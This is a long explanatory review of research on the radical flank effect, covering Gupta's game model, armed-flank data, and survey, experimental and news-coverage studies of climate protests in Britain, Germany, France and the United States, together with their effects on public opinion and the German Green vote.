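Haines also credited the radicals with four major laws of 1964 and 1965, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. These laws, passed during a racial crisis, met old demands of the moderate organisations. Morgan describes them as responses to actual and threatened violence by groups like the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. However, the Black Panther Party began in October 1966, more than a year after the last of these laws passed. If radicals helped win these laws, the credit belongs mainly to earlier activists, most of whom were nonviolent.

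### How the effect might work

In the contrast effect, the mechanism Freeman had in mind, a moderate group looks more reasonable because people compare it with a radical one. In an assimilation effect, the radicals' bad reputation spreads to the moderates. Both can occur at the same time in different audiences. An environment minister who meets campaigners every week can probably tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, while a voter who skims the headlines may not.

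Simpson and colleagues suggest that contrast is more likely when people learn about the radical and moderate groups within a short time. If months pass in between, people may remember only that some climate activists did something outrageous, and hold it against the next climate group they hear about.

Radicals can also create a crisis that makes moderates the preferred negotiating partner, even if nobody's opinion of the moderates improves. When Rainforest Action Network threatened the office supplier Staples with protests over recycled paper, the company asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help resolving the dispute.

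A radical demand may also change which other demands seem open to discussion. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the American labour movement, in which collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised. Researchers have made a similar argument about fossil-fuel divestment. Unlike contrast, this mechanism improves the standing of an idea, so it could help a politician or think tank that the public doesn't associate with the movement.

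Repression can harm moderates even if the public distinguishes them from the radicals. Ellefsen (2018), in *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects*, studied Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign to close Europe's largest animal-testing laboratory. Its public wing held protests and sit-ins, while a covert wing sabotaged the company's property and attacked its executives. According to Faunalytics' summary of the research, *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*, many of the laboratory's business partners cut their ties, mainly because they feared becoming targets. Public approval of the campaign fell, which made it easier for the government to act against it. The police then pursued the moderate organisers, who were easier to find than the saboteurs. As the campaign weakened, some of the businesses resumed working with the laboratory.

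### Radical tactics and radical demands

A group can be radical in its methods, in how much change it wants, or in its rhetoric and refusal to compromise. Chenoweth and Schock separate these three because earlier studies often mixed them together. Extinction Rebellion in its marching phase has demands more radical than its methods. Just Stop Oil's methods were more radical than its demands in its early years, when it blocked roads to call for an end to new oil and gas licences, a policy the Labour Party also came to support.

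How a radical flank can help or harm moderates depends partly on whether its tactics or its demands are radical. A blockade may make a march look reasonable even if both groups want the same law. But if the radicals ask for no more than the moderates, they do little to make the moderates' demand look modest. A government also cannot reward only the moderates by adopting a policy both groups want, although it can give the moderates the credit or a seat at the negotiations. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, including one on climate groups, a flank's tactics affected support for moderates, while its agenda made little difference.

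### Gupta's game

In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modelled the strategic side of the problem as a game. The moderates first choose whether to distance themselves clearly from the radicals. The authorities then concede or refuse. If they refuse, the outcome depends on whether they are strong enough to suppress the movement.

| | Authorities concede | Strong authorities refuse | Weak authorities refuse |
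|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderates distance themselves** | Only the moderates gain: positive flank effect | The whole movement declines | Radicals gain and moderates lose: negative flank effect |
| **Moderates do not** | The whole movement gains | The whole movement declines | The whole movement gains |

Gupta calls the effect "negative" only when the radicals gain at the moderates' expense. Under the broader definition, it can be negative even if the radicals lose too.

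Some invented numbers can illustrate how the players reason when the government is weak and everyone knows it. Higher numbers are better, and the last column shows what happens if the policy becomes more costly for the government.

| Moderates | Government | Moderates' payoff | Government's payoff | Government's payoff, costlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance themselves | Concedes | 3 | −2 | −5 |
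| Distance themselves | Refuses | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay with radicals | Concedes | 1 | −5 | −8 |
| Stay with radicals | Refuses | 1 | −6 | −9 |

The solution to the game starts with the government's decision. If the moderates have distanced themselves from the radicals, the government loses 2 by conceding and 4 by refusing, because refusal lets the disruption continue. It therefore concedes, and the moderates get 3. If the moderates have stayed with the radicals, the government also concedes, because a united movement would win anyway after a longer fight. The moderates then get 1, because they share both the influence and the bad reputation with the radicals. Knowing this, the moderates distance themselves, and the flank effect is positive.

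Now suppose the policy starts to anger the governing party's own voters, so the government loses 3 more whenever it adopts the policy. It now loses 5 by conceding to the moderates but still loses 4 if the disruption continues. The government refuses, frustrated supporters move to the radicals, and the moderates end up with −1. The effect turns negative once the government loses more by conceding to the moderates than by putting up with the disruption.

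Moderates who expected this would have stayed with the radicals and received 1. The negative effect in this example therefore depends on the moderates either misjudging the government or having condemned the radicals before the costs changed, since a public condemnation is hard to take back.

If the government could easily suppress the movement, it would refuse no matter what the moderates did. In the game, the public plays no part and the radicals' behaviour is fixed. In practice, radicals may escalate when the moderates disown them, and voters may not believe that the two groups are separate.

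### When a positive effect is more likely

*Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis on the civil rights movement, sets out the five variables behind Gupta's theory. A flank effect can occur only if the movement has split into different groups and the authorities recognise the split. Whether the effect helps or harms the moderates then depends on whether they can distance themselves from the radicals, how vulnerable the authorities are and how much the authorities would lose by making concessions.

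*Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) examined the Texas women's movement's campaign for an equal rights amendment to the state constitution from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. It found that conflict within the movement helped because moderates could publicly distance themselves from radicals when appealing to politicians.

But moderates can lose influence by distancing themselves from radicals when that influence depends on fear of the radicals. The public wing of the animal-rights campaign was officially separate from the covert wing but did not condemn it. Organisers told Ellefsen that this unity kept businesses frightened. It also left the organisers exposed when the police began making arrests. A group should make the separation as clear as possible if it wants to look respectable, but has a reason to keep it vague if it relies on intimidation.

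A radical flank may also be more likely to help moderates when change already has momentum, because officials then have less to lose by granting a moderate version of it to quieten the radicals. But the effect is also harder to detect in these cases, because the moderates might have won the same concession without any radicals.

Polarisation is likely to hurt moderates. Politicians on a strong opposing side gain by treating moderates and radicals as one group, as Grant Shapps did when he tied Labour to Just Stop Oil. Simpson and colleagues expect such attacks to weaken any positive radical flank effect and perhaps reverse it.

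The effect may also depend on how strong the radical flank is. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on the Israeli settlement movement, proposes that a weak flank makes the centre look moderate, while a strong one damages the whole movement's credibility. It finds that weak flanks helped expand Israeli control of West Bank territory in 1967–1983 and since 1997, whereas a strong flank in 1990–1996 hurt the settlers' reputation and electoral prospects. These are three periods in one unusual conflict, so other differences between the periods could explain the result.

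### Evidence from armed flanks

Most studies of flank effects examine a single movement, often one that succeeded. Chenoweth and Schock instead compared the 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns in the dataset behind the 3.5% rule. They recorded whether an armed group was active in the country at the same time, either as part of the movement or separately from it.

| Armed flank | Campaigns | Succeeded |
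|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Within the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Outside the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Campaigns with an armed flank succeeded less often, but the overall difference was not statistically significant, with or without controls for factors such as democracy, state capacity and population. The result for flanks within the movement was somewhat stronger, but it met only a lenient standard of significance and disappeared in the fuller models.

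The raw figures are consistent with nonviolent campaigns that had an armed flank succeeding anywhere from about 33 percentage points less often to about 4 points more often than those without one. An armed flank therefore looks unlikely to bring a large benefit on average, and it could do substantial harm. The 60% success rate for campaigns without an armed flank is too high if most of the failed nonviolent campaigns missing from the dataset also had none.

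Armed flanks may harm nonviolent campaigns by discouraging people from taking part. Campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without, after adjusting for national population. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed. But activists could instead be taking up arms because a nonviolent campaign is failing to attract people.

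Chenoweth and Schock looked at four campaigns in which the armed struggle had begun earlier or had emerged when participation was at its peak. They concluded that armed flanks seriously harmed the failed campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa in 1952–1961. They found both helpful and harmful effects in the successful campaigns in the Philippines in 1983–1986 and South Africa in 1983–1994. Armed groups can protect unarmed ones, as the Deacons for Defense and Justice did when they guarded CORE activists in Louisiana in 1964.

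This evidence applies only loosely to climate protest. The "moderates" in these campaigns were trying to overthrow governments, often with mass strikes and boycotts, and their radical counterparts used guns. Throwing soup at a painting gives the police a much weaker excuse for repression than armed violence does, and little reason for other campaigners to fear for their lives.

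## Evidence on the radical flank effect in climate protest

Researchers have looked for a radical flank effect in climate protest with survey experiments, a survey taken around real protests and an analysis of German news. Most found that radicals made moderate groups slightly more popular with at least some audiences. However, the largest experiment found no gain, and nobody has yet shown that a gain lasts.

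### Moderates beside a violent group

Simpson and colleagues ran the best-known test, which consisted of two survey experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. In the climate experiment, 1,656 people first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. In some versions the group organised peaceful marches and teach-ins, while in others its activists damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers also varied the group's demand, which was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year.

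Everyone then read the same description of a second invented group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

Average support for Global Warming Warning was 73.15 out of 100 among people who had read about the violent tactics, compared with 69.31 among those who had read about the peaceful ones. The standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers varied, was about 27.8 points, so the 3.84-point gap is about 0.14 standard deviations.

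The effect is smaller than 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the violent tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be from about 1 to 6.5 points. Willingness to act for the moderate group, for example by signing its petition, rose by a similar amount, from 49 to 53 out of 100.

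Climate Action Today's demands hardly affected average support for Global Warming Warning, which was about 71 whether Climate Action Today wanted change in 15 years or in one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from a group's actions than from its stated demands, since it can word those demands to make a good impression. In their experiment on animal rights groups, tactics also had an effect on support, of 0.14 standard deviations, while demands had no clear effect. The gain from tactics did not depend on whether people were Democrats, Republicans or independents in either experiment.

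Both experiments compared a violent second group with a peaceful one. No participants read about the moderates alone, so the results cannot show whether moderates are better off with a radical flank than without one. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast between them more likely. Throwing stones at employees' cars is much more extreme than sitting in a road, so protesters who only block traffic may not produce the same contrast.

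Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *The Radical Flank* and found one much larger effect and one that could be due to chance. In their British experiment, 485 participants read about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to climate-friendly catering. One group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. The other, SuperGreens, either demonstrated peacefully and collected signatures, or harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Participants then said whether they would join each group's protests or give it money. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 3.36 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations.

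In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, 455 people read about two anti-fracking groups. Support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.16 standard deviations when the other group rioted and destroyed property. The contrast mainly hurt the radicals, who received less support when paired with a peaceful group than with another violent one. Dasch and colleagues note that the American article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. The shared past may have made it harder for American readers to see the peaceful group as different.

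The American moderates gained about half a point among participants with strong environmental sympathies and nothing among the least sympathetic. The difference between these two groups of participants was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that a radical flank helps only with people who already care about the environment.

The British result also only partly fits the contrast effect. Simpson and colleagues found that people considered the moderates' tactics less radical after reading about violence. Dasch and colleagues' British participants rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 out of 7, compared with 2.08), which is weak evidence of assimilation, even though PlanetVeg gained support overall.

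Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and did not find the same large effect. The estimated effect was 0.03 standard deviations, but with so few participants, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. The result counts against a gain of 0.50 but is compatible with one of 0.14. Only 27% of the American participants were conservative, compared with 48% in the British experiment, and many seem to have read the comprehension questions carelessly.

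*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, which reports a much larger experiment with 8,001 participants in France, found no evidence that reading about extreme tactics increased support for a more moderate climate group. The sample size makes this result harder to set aside. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four protests and the control group, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 almost every time. The French tactics, such as blocking public transport, were also closer to what climate activists do. The small American gain may depend on violence against people, on the American public or on something else about the materials, and no experiment has yet separated these possibilities.

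### Moderates who disown the radicals

In all these experiments the moderates said nothing about the radicals, but real organisations often have to comment because journalists ask them. *They're going too far* varied the moderates' response in an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, none of them activists. The researchers adapted the two groups from Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment. The first group again used either moderate or radical tactics, and the second, which was always moderate, either endorsed the first or distanced itself from it.

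When the other group was radical instead of moderate, support rose by about 0.48 standard deviations for moderates who distanced themselves from it, but by only 0.07 for those who endorsed it, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents also considered the moderates who distanced themselves less radical and identified with them more.

This is consistent with Gupta's argument that moderates benefit only if they clearly distance themselves from the radicals. It also suggests that endorsing radicals does less harm than many campaigners fear. Moderates who did so missed a gain in popularity, but they were no less popular than moderates who endorsed another peaceful group.

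The effect of 0.48 probably overstates what a real organisation could expect. It compares disowning a radical group with disowning a peaceful one, and respondents found moderates who disowned a peaceful group rather cold. The experiment also had no version in which the moderates stayed silent. Older women were hard to recruit, so the sample contained 96 women over 65 instead of the planned 176.

Moderate groups can distance themselves from radical ones without disagreeing about the problem. Climate Matters advises both to emphasise the grievances they share, because radicals can draw attention to those grievances. A moderate organisation could follow this advice and still condemn a blockade, as long as it then talked about a shared grievance such as oil licences.

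The experiments differ widely in size as well as in their results:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in moderates' support beside radicals (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate groups, United States | 1,656 | +0.14 |
| Animal rights groups, United States | 1,116 | +0.14 |
| University catering, United Kingdom | 485 | +0.50 |
| University catering, repeated in the United States | 127 | +0.03, not significant |
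| Anti-fracking groups, United States | 455 | +0.16, not significant |
| Climate groups, France | 8,001 | No evidence of a gain |
| Climate groups, Austria, moderates distance themselves | 1,407 in both Austrian versions | +0.48 |
| Climate groups, Austria, moderates endorse the other group | | +0.07, not significant |

### Friends of the Earth and the M25 protests

Researchers looked for the effect outside an experiment during Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 in November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and chose Friends of the Earth as the moderate group. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the protests began, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Ostarek and colleagues, including Brent Simpson from the earlier experiments, published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

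Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. On a separate question about the organisation's goals, the figure rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this second rise as evidence of a radical flank effect and converts it into 2.02 million additional supporters. The fund pays for disruptive campaigns, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

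The rise in support for Friends of the Earth is not enough on its own to show a radical flank effect. The survey had no control group, because almost anyone in Britain could have heard about the protests. The UN climate summit COP27 was also competing for the same news coverage. It ran from 6 to 18 November, before, during and after the blockade. Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys as well. Social Change Lab attributes that rise mainly to the summit and accepts that the summit could also explain the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

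The better evidence comes from comparing changes between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more, on average by 0.09 points for each additional point of awareness. If the two changes were unrelated, chance would produce a link this strong less than 1% of the time. Greater awareness also went with stronger identification with Friends of the Earth.

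Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative but not statistically significant. Social Change Lab argues that the summit is therefore unlikely to explain the link with Friends of the Earth, because people who had followed the summit should also have become more supportive of climate policies.

The argument is reasonable, but the effect it supports is smaller than the headline figures. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.09 gives an increase in support of about 0.02 points, while average support rose by 0.06. So even if the whole link is causal, rising awareness explains about a third of the increase. A third of the 2.6 percentage point rise would be slightly under one point. This estimate is rough because the protests may also have affected people who already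 knew Just Stop Oil well and reported no change in awareness.

The link may not be entirely causal either. Respondents rated their own awareness, and 92% said in the second survey that they had heard of Just Stop Oil, a figure Social Change Lab itself considers too high. The first survey may have led some people to notice the group in the news afterwards. People who followed the news closely that fortnight may also have come across Friends of the Earth more often and formed a favourable opinion of it without comparing it with any other group. The share of people who felt neutral about its goals fell, as one would expect if some were simply becoming familiar with them.

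The questionnaire also asked about both organisations together, which may have made the difference between them more obvious than in daily life. Friends of the Earth is an old, well-known charity, so a small new group that few people can tell apart from Just Stop Oil might not benefit in the same way.

There were some signs that the protests divided people. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who identified with it weakly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness and support, but much weaker when they looked at changes over the two weeks, which are better evidence of what the protests did.

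### Fridays for Future in the German news

Mayrhofer and colleagues used German news coverage to follow a moderate group from August 2018 to October 2023. Their data consist of 2,376 articles about Fridays for Future or Last Generation and 225,121 reader comments. They chose that end date so that the dispute over Thunberg's statements on Gaza would not affect the results.

The study compared what followed months with many articles about Last Generation to what followed months with many articles about Fridays for Future itself. If Fridays for Future fared better after the coverage of Last Generation, this counted as a positive radical flank effect. By this definition, an effect can be positive without any rise in support.

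In news articles, portrayals of Fridays for Future became less favourable after heavy coverage of the group itself, but held steady after heavy coverage of Last Generation. For every ten additional articles in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable portrayal of Fridays for Future were 20% higher if the articles concerned Last Generation than if they concerned Fridays for Future. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that journalists may tire of a moderate group they write about repeatedly. Alternatively, Fridays for Future may have received the most coverage when it was involved in a controversy. In either case, the evidence does not show that Last Generation led the press to portray Fridays for Future more favourably.

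Readers' comments did show rises and falls, and their direction depended on the outlet. Nearly all the comments came from the left-leaning Zeit and the right-leaning Welt, so the researchers analysed only those two. Effects per ten additional articles in the previous 30 days were:

| Change in the odds of a more favourable comment on Fridays for Future | Zeit (left-leaning) | Welt (right-leaning) |
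|---|---|---|
| After coverage of Last Generation | +7% | −5% |
| After coverage of Fridays for Future | −10% | +4% |

These changes are modest. If 40% of comments in Zeit were favourable, a 7% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 41.6%. If 10% were favourable in Welt, a 5% decrease in the odds would lower the share to about 9.5%. A contrast effect among sympathetic readers and an assimilation effect among hostile ones would explain the pattern. Simpson and colleagues found no such difference between Democrats and Republicans, but they surveyed ordinary participants, whereas people who comment on news sites are unusually keen to argue about politics.

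The short-term gains did not accumulate. The total number of articles about Last Generation made no difference to how favourably journalists portrayed Fridays for Future in the long run. Comments in Zeit became more favourable over time, but the odds of a favourable comment rose by only 7% for every 100 articles about Last Generation, compared with 14% for every 100 about Fridays for Future. Mayrhofer and colleagues treat the smaller rise as a negative long-term effect. This effect is difficult to separate from other trends, because a running total of articles can only increase and many other things changed over the same years.

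The largest shift in the comments came after Last Generation began its blockades in January 2022, when the odds of a favourable comment in Welt fell by almost 40%. Comments in Zeit did not change significantly. Under the researchers' definition, the shift in Welt was not a radical flank effect, because it was a drop in the level of favourable comments rather than a change in the trend over time. It could still mean that the radicals damaged Fridays for Future's reputation among conservative readers. But Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and the energy crisis that followed may also have made those readers less patient with climate activists.

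The language model that rated the texts agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. However, the researchers first excluded 40 of the 310 sample texts, presumably the hardest to classify, because the judges had reached no majority on them. The researchers also expected anger in articles about Last Generation to influence later views of Fridays for Future, but its effect did not reliably differ from that of anger in articles about Fridays for Future itself.

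Radicals might also harm moderates indirectly, by making journalists more hostile to all climate protest. In the donation experiment by Bechtoldt and colleagues, donations were lower after a negatively worded report, by about the same amount for a moderate protest as for a radical one, though this drop could be due to chance. Negative wording also lowered the perceived acceptability of the moderate protest more than that of the radical one, which people already considered fairly unacceptable.

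The researchers point out that that experiment did not test the radical flank effect, because participants read about only one protest. There is little sign that the indirect harm occurred in Germany. Articles about Fridays for Future did not become reliably less favourable in either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets after Last Generation appeared.

### What the gains are worth

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the wider research on protest and public attitudes in 2025. According to Climate Matters, they found that protest can shift opinion in either direction, that it usually does shift opinion, and that violence tends to do harm. The German comments fit the first finding well. The finding that protest usually shifts opinion fits less well, because there was no clear gain for moderates in the French experiment, Kane's replication or the American fracking experiment. The French study appeared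 as a preprint and Kane posted the replication online, while most of the positive results are in journals, so reading only the journals would probably give too favourable an impression of the effect.

Violence reduces support for the group that uses it even when it helps the group's moderate allies. In Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. Radicals may consider this worthwhile if they have few supporters to lose and the moderates negotiate with ministers, but it is a bad result for them if they also need recruits and money.

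Less is known about how long a gain lasts. The experiments measured opinions within minutes, and the M25 survey ended less than two weeks after the protests. Only the German analysis covers years, and it found no lasting benefit. A short-lived gain could still help an organisation that asked for donations or a meeting with a minister in the week of a blockade.

None of these studies recorded whether moderate organisations gained members or donations. Income data like those Haines used for civil rights groups should exist for climate groups too, since charities such as Friends of the Earth keep records of donations and new members. Comparing monthly figures from several organisations with the dates of disruptive protests would show whether people who say they support a moderate group also join it or give it money.

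## Effects on public opinion and elections

The 2019 school strikes probably won the German Greens some votes, and public concern about climate change has tended to rise slightly after large protests. These findings come from field studies of what people did or believed after real protests. The evidence on road blockades is much weaker, and most studies of public concern cover only a few weeks.

### A natural experiment: rain on Earth Day

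Protests tend to be largest where people already care about the cause, which makes their effects hard to isolate. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Daniel Hungerman illustrates this with the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. One would expect a big celebration in Boulder, Colorado, and a smaller one in Gary, Indiana. If people in Boulder still cared more about the environment 20 years later, Earth Day might not have contributed to the difference.

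Hungerman and Moorthy (2021), in *Every Day is Earth Day*, used the weather to get around this problem. Between 20 and 25 million Americans, roughly one in ten, joined marches, teach-ins and litter clean-ups on the first Earth Day in 1970. The organisers had picked the date in advance, so which places had rain was largely a matter of chance.

Places that are usually wet in April may differ politically from places that are usually dry. The researchers therefore subtracted each county's average rainfall for 22 April from its rainfall on that date in 1970. They then compared people living in places that had been wetter than usual with people living in places that had been drier than usual, using a national survey that asked between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, about the right amount or too much on the environment.

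Answers were scored from 1 ("too little") to 3 ("too much"). Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, an extra 4 millimetres of rain that day (one standard deviation) was associated with an average answer about 0.05 points closer to "too much". The difference was small (about 0.08 standard deviations), but it appeared up to 23 years after a single day of events. It was weaker among older people. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference, which suggests that the effect came from Earth Day rather than some hidden trait of rainy places.

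The method assumes that the rain affected later attitudes only by spoiling Earth Day, and nobody can test that directly. It also requires that rain did spoil Earth Day, and the evidence for that is thin. In a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, only 48 recalled joining a demonstration in 1970. Four millimetres of rain lowered the share who recalled doing so by slightly under one percentage point, and the result changed with the statistical model.

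Such a small fall in turnout is hard to reconcile with the change in attitudes. If one person in 100 stayed at home and only those people's views changed, each would have had to move about five points on a two-point scale. Rain may also have shortened events or reduced local news coverage, as Hungerman and Moorthy suggest, and people who had picked up litter may not have counted that as a demonstration. If these explanations don't account for the gap, the estimated effect on attitudes is too large.

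Rain also falls across whole regions, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer independent comparisons. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other April days between 1968 and 1990. Rain on those days was rarely linked to young people's attitudes as strongly as rain on Earth Day was.

### School strikes and the German Green vote

Most school strikers were too young to vote, so they could affect elections only through other people. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they did so in Germany.

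The researchers first had to find out where the strikers came from, since many had travelled to a nearby city and reliable counts were scarce. They compiled a list of 3,906 climate protests in 2019 and obtained anonymised mobile-phone data on daily journeys within and between German counties. If 1,000 people normally travel from one county to another on a Friday, and 1,400 do so on the day of a strike in the second county, the method counts the 400 extra journeys as participation. It also predicted how many away fans travelled to professional football matches, which suggests that it can detect this kind of crowd.

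The researchers then calculated how much the Green vote share had changed in each county since the previous election of the same type. This gave 960 results from European, state and federal elections between May 2019 and September 2021. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Green share rose by 0.76 percentage points more, about 5% of the party's earlier average of 15.4%.

Looking at changes controls for permanent differences between counties, such as a university town's usual preference for the Greens. But some counties might have been moving toward the Greens anyway. The researchers found no sign of this in earlier elections, even after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident made the environment a prominent issue in Germany.

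They also used rainfall on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, much as the Earth Day study did. Wetter counties had fewer strikers, both that day and later, and smaller Green gains. This method gave a smaller effect of 0.43 points, which was barely statistically significant. A more conventional calculation gave a much larger but very imprecise estimate that was not statistically significant. The rainfall evidence therefore adds only modest support to the main result.

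The political scientist António Valentim also studied the strikes, comparing German municipalities in "Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes", which LSE (2025) lists as a working paper. According to the Climate Emergency Fund, he found that strikes raised the Green vote by 2.16% and each additional strike raised it by roughly 0.5%. These are probably percentage points, since Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism* reports a gain of 2 to 2.5 points in areas exposed to the strikes.

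Valentim's and Fabel's results can both be right, because Valentim's figures concern exposure to protests and Fabel's concern the number of participants. However, a town that holds repeated strikes probably also has many committed young environmentalists, so the Greens might have gained more there than elsewhere even without the strikes.

### Why the Green vote rose

The strikes seem to have changed which party people voted for more than whether they voted. Fabel and colleagues found that turnout was about 0.14 points higher where strike participation was one standard deviation higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had not voted at the previous election were no more likely to plan to vote Green in areas with many strikers than elsewhere.

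Children may have persuaded their parents to support the Greens. In a survey of 76,563 people, the share intending to switch to the party was 0.46 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of local participation, but only among people who lived with children. The link also appeared only among people aged 31 to 55, who are the most likely to have children at school.

The survey had no questions about whether respondents' children had gone on strike or talked about it at home. However, the Green vote also rose in counties whose residents had travelled to strikes elsewhere, which their neighbours would have been less likely to notice. If anything, this link was stronger than the link with strikes in the home county. This fits the idea that strikers influenced their families and friends, although young people who travel to a protest may already come from unusually green families.

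Green members of parliament also posted more about the climate when more people in their constituencies were protesting, and local newspapers published about 9% more articles on the subject. These changes were probably not the main reason for the Green gains, because people without children could read the same posts and articles and did not switch to the Greens.

It is less clear which parties lost these votes. In the election results, the Left, the liberal Free Democrats and the far-right AfD did worse where participation was higher. In the survey, the parents who switched had mostly voted for the Christian Democrats or Social Democrats, the two largest parties.

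The Greens were also gaining support before the strikes began. In October 2018 they won more than 17% of the vote in Bavaria and almost 20% in Hesse, when the weekly strikes had barely reached Germany. Franziska Holz and colleagues at the German Institute for Economic Research found that climate concern in the country has been growing since 2013.

The salience of environmental issues changed much more suddenly than public concern about them. The share of Germans who named environmental protection among the country's most pressing issues rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019. By the second half of that year, the Greens were level with the conservatives in the polls, according to *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020).

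Comparing counties cannot show how much of this national surge the strikes caused, because the comparison leaves out any effect of national news coverage. Hot, dry summers and the Greens' existing momentum could also have had a nationwide effect.

### Concern about climate change after protests

Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl studied 17 German protests between 2016 and 2020 in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*. They chose protests that had appeared on the evening news of both main public broadcasters. Using 24,535 observations from a large household survey conducted throughout those years, they compared people interviewed in the days before a protest with people interviewed in the days after.

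The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest. In 2015, 81% of Germans were already concerned. At that level, a rise of 1.2 points means about one in 16 of the unconcerned became concerned. The share who were very concerned did not clearly increase. The effect was smaller when more people were concerned beforehand, so later protests may have had fewer people left to persuade.

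Concern was still higher 29 to 42 days after a protest, although the result for days 15 to 28 was not statistically significant. Beyond about six weeks, too few interviews were free of overlap with other protests to track the effect of a single protest.

Brehm and Gruhl found that concern about climate change rose by about 1.0 points after Fridays for Future strikes and 1.6 points after civil disobedience, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Concern did not clearly fall in any group, including right-leaning respondents. But most of the civil disobedience was by Ende Gelände, a group that blocks coal mines and power plants. The data end before Last Generation began delaying commuters, so they don't cover reactions to those protests.

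In Britain, researchers have concentrated on Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London in April 2019. For *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick surveyed a nationally representative panel of 832 people before, during and after the occupation. Environmental concern rose across the country. The public became slightly more divided over activism, but overall support for it did not fall.

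Other events that month could have contributed to the rise. The BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary about climate change during the occupation, and Thunberg visited London. Kenward and Brick therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,441 people saw different media reports about the protests. Material produced by activists increased dissatisfaction with the government. This is better evidence of causation, but most people would not normally have seen this material.

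*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022), by Kountouris and Williams, uses a separate household survey that was already under way when the occupation began. It compares people interviewed around that time on subjects including sustainable lifestyles and support for environmental policy. Kenward and Brick cite it as suggesting that attitudes became greener, but Streyczek cites it as finding no effect, so it is weak evidence that the occupation changed public opinion.

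### Last Generation and support for the Greens

Streyczek used the same German household survey as Brehm and Gruhl to study Last Generation's protests in 2022. The study compared people interviewed in the two weeks before and after a protest in their area, and subtracted any change over the same days in areas without protests. To isolate the effect of each protest, it excluded places that had another one within two weeks. The exclusion left 29 protests and 1,068 respondents in the affected areas, and must have removed most of the protests in Berlin, where the group was most active.

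Neither support for the Greens nor worry about the climate changed significantly after the protests. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain or loss, as a comparison with the other German results makes clear:

| Study and outcome | Estimated change (percentage points) | Plausible range (95%) | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabel and colleagues: Green vote, per standard deviation of strike participation | +0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 | Elections up to September 2021 |
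| The same, using rain on the first strike day | +0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 | Elections up to September 2021 |
| Brehm and Gruhl: share concerned about climate change | +1.2 | About 0.3 to 2.1 | Two weeks |
| Streyczek: share preferring the Greens | +1.3 | About −5 to 7 | Two weeks |
| Streyczek: share very worried about the climate | +3.2 | About −6 to 12 | Two weeks |

Support for the Greens rose briefly a day or two before the protests, mainly among people who read the news every day. The protests can hardly have caused this, because the group rarely announced them in advance. Streyczek suspects that environmental news stories both changed opinion and prompted activists to protest. If so, a study that compared opinion before and after a protest would count the effect of the news as an effect of the protest. Studies of global school strikes are less prone to this problem because organisers set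 the dates well in advance.

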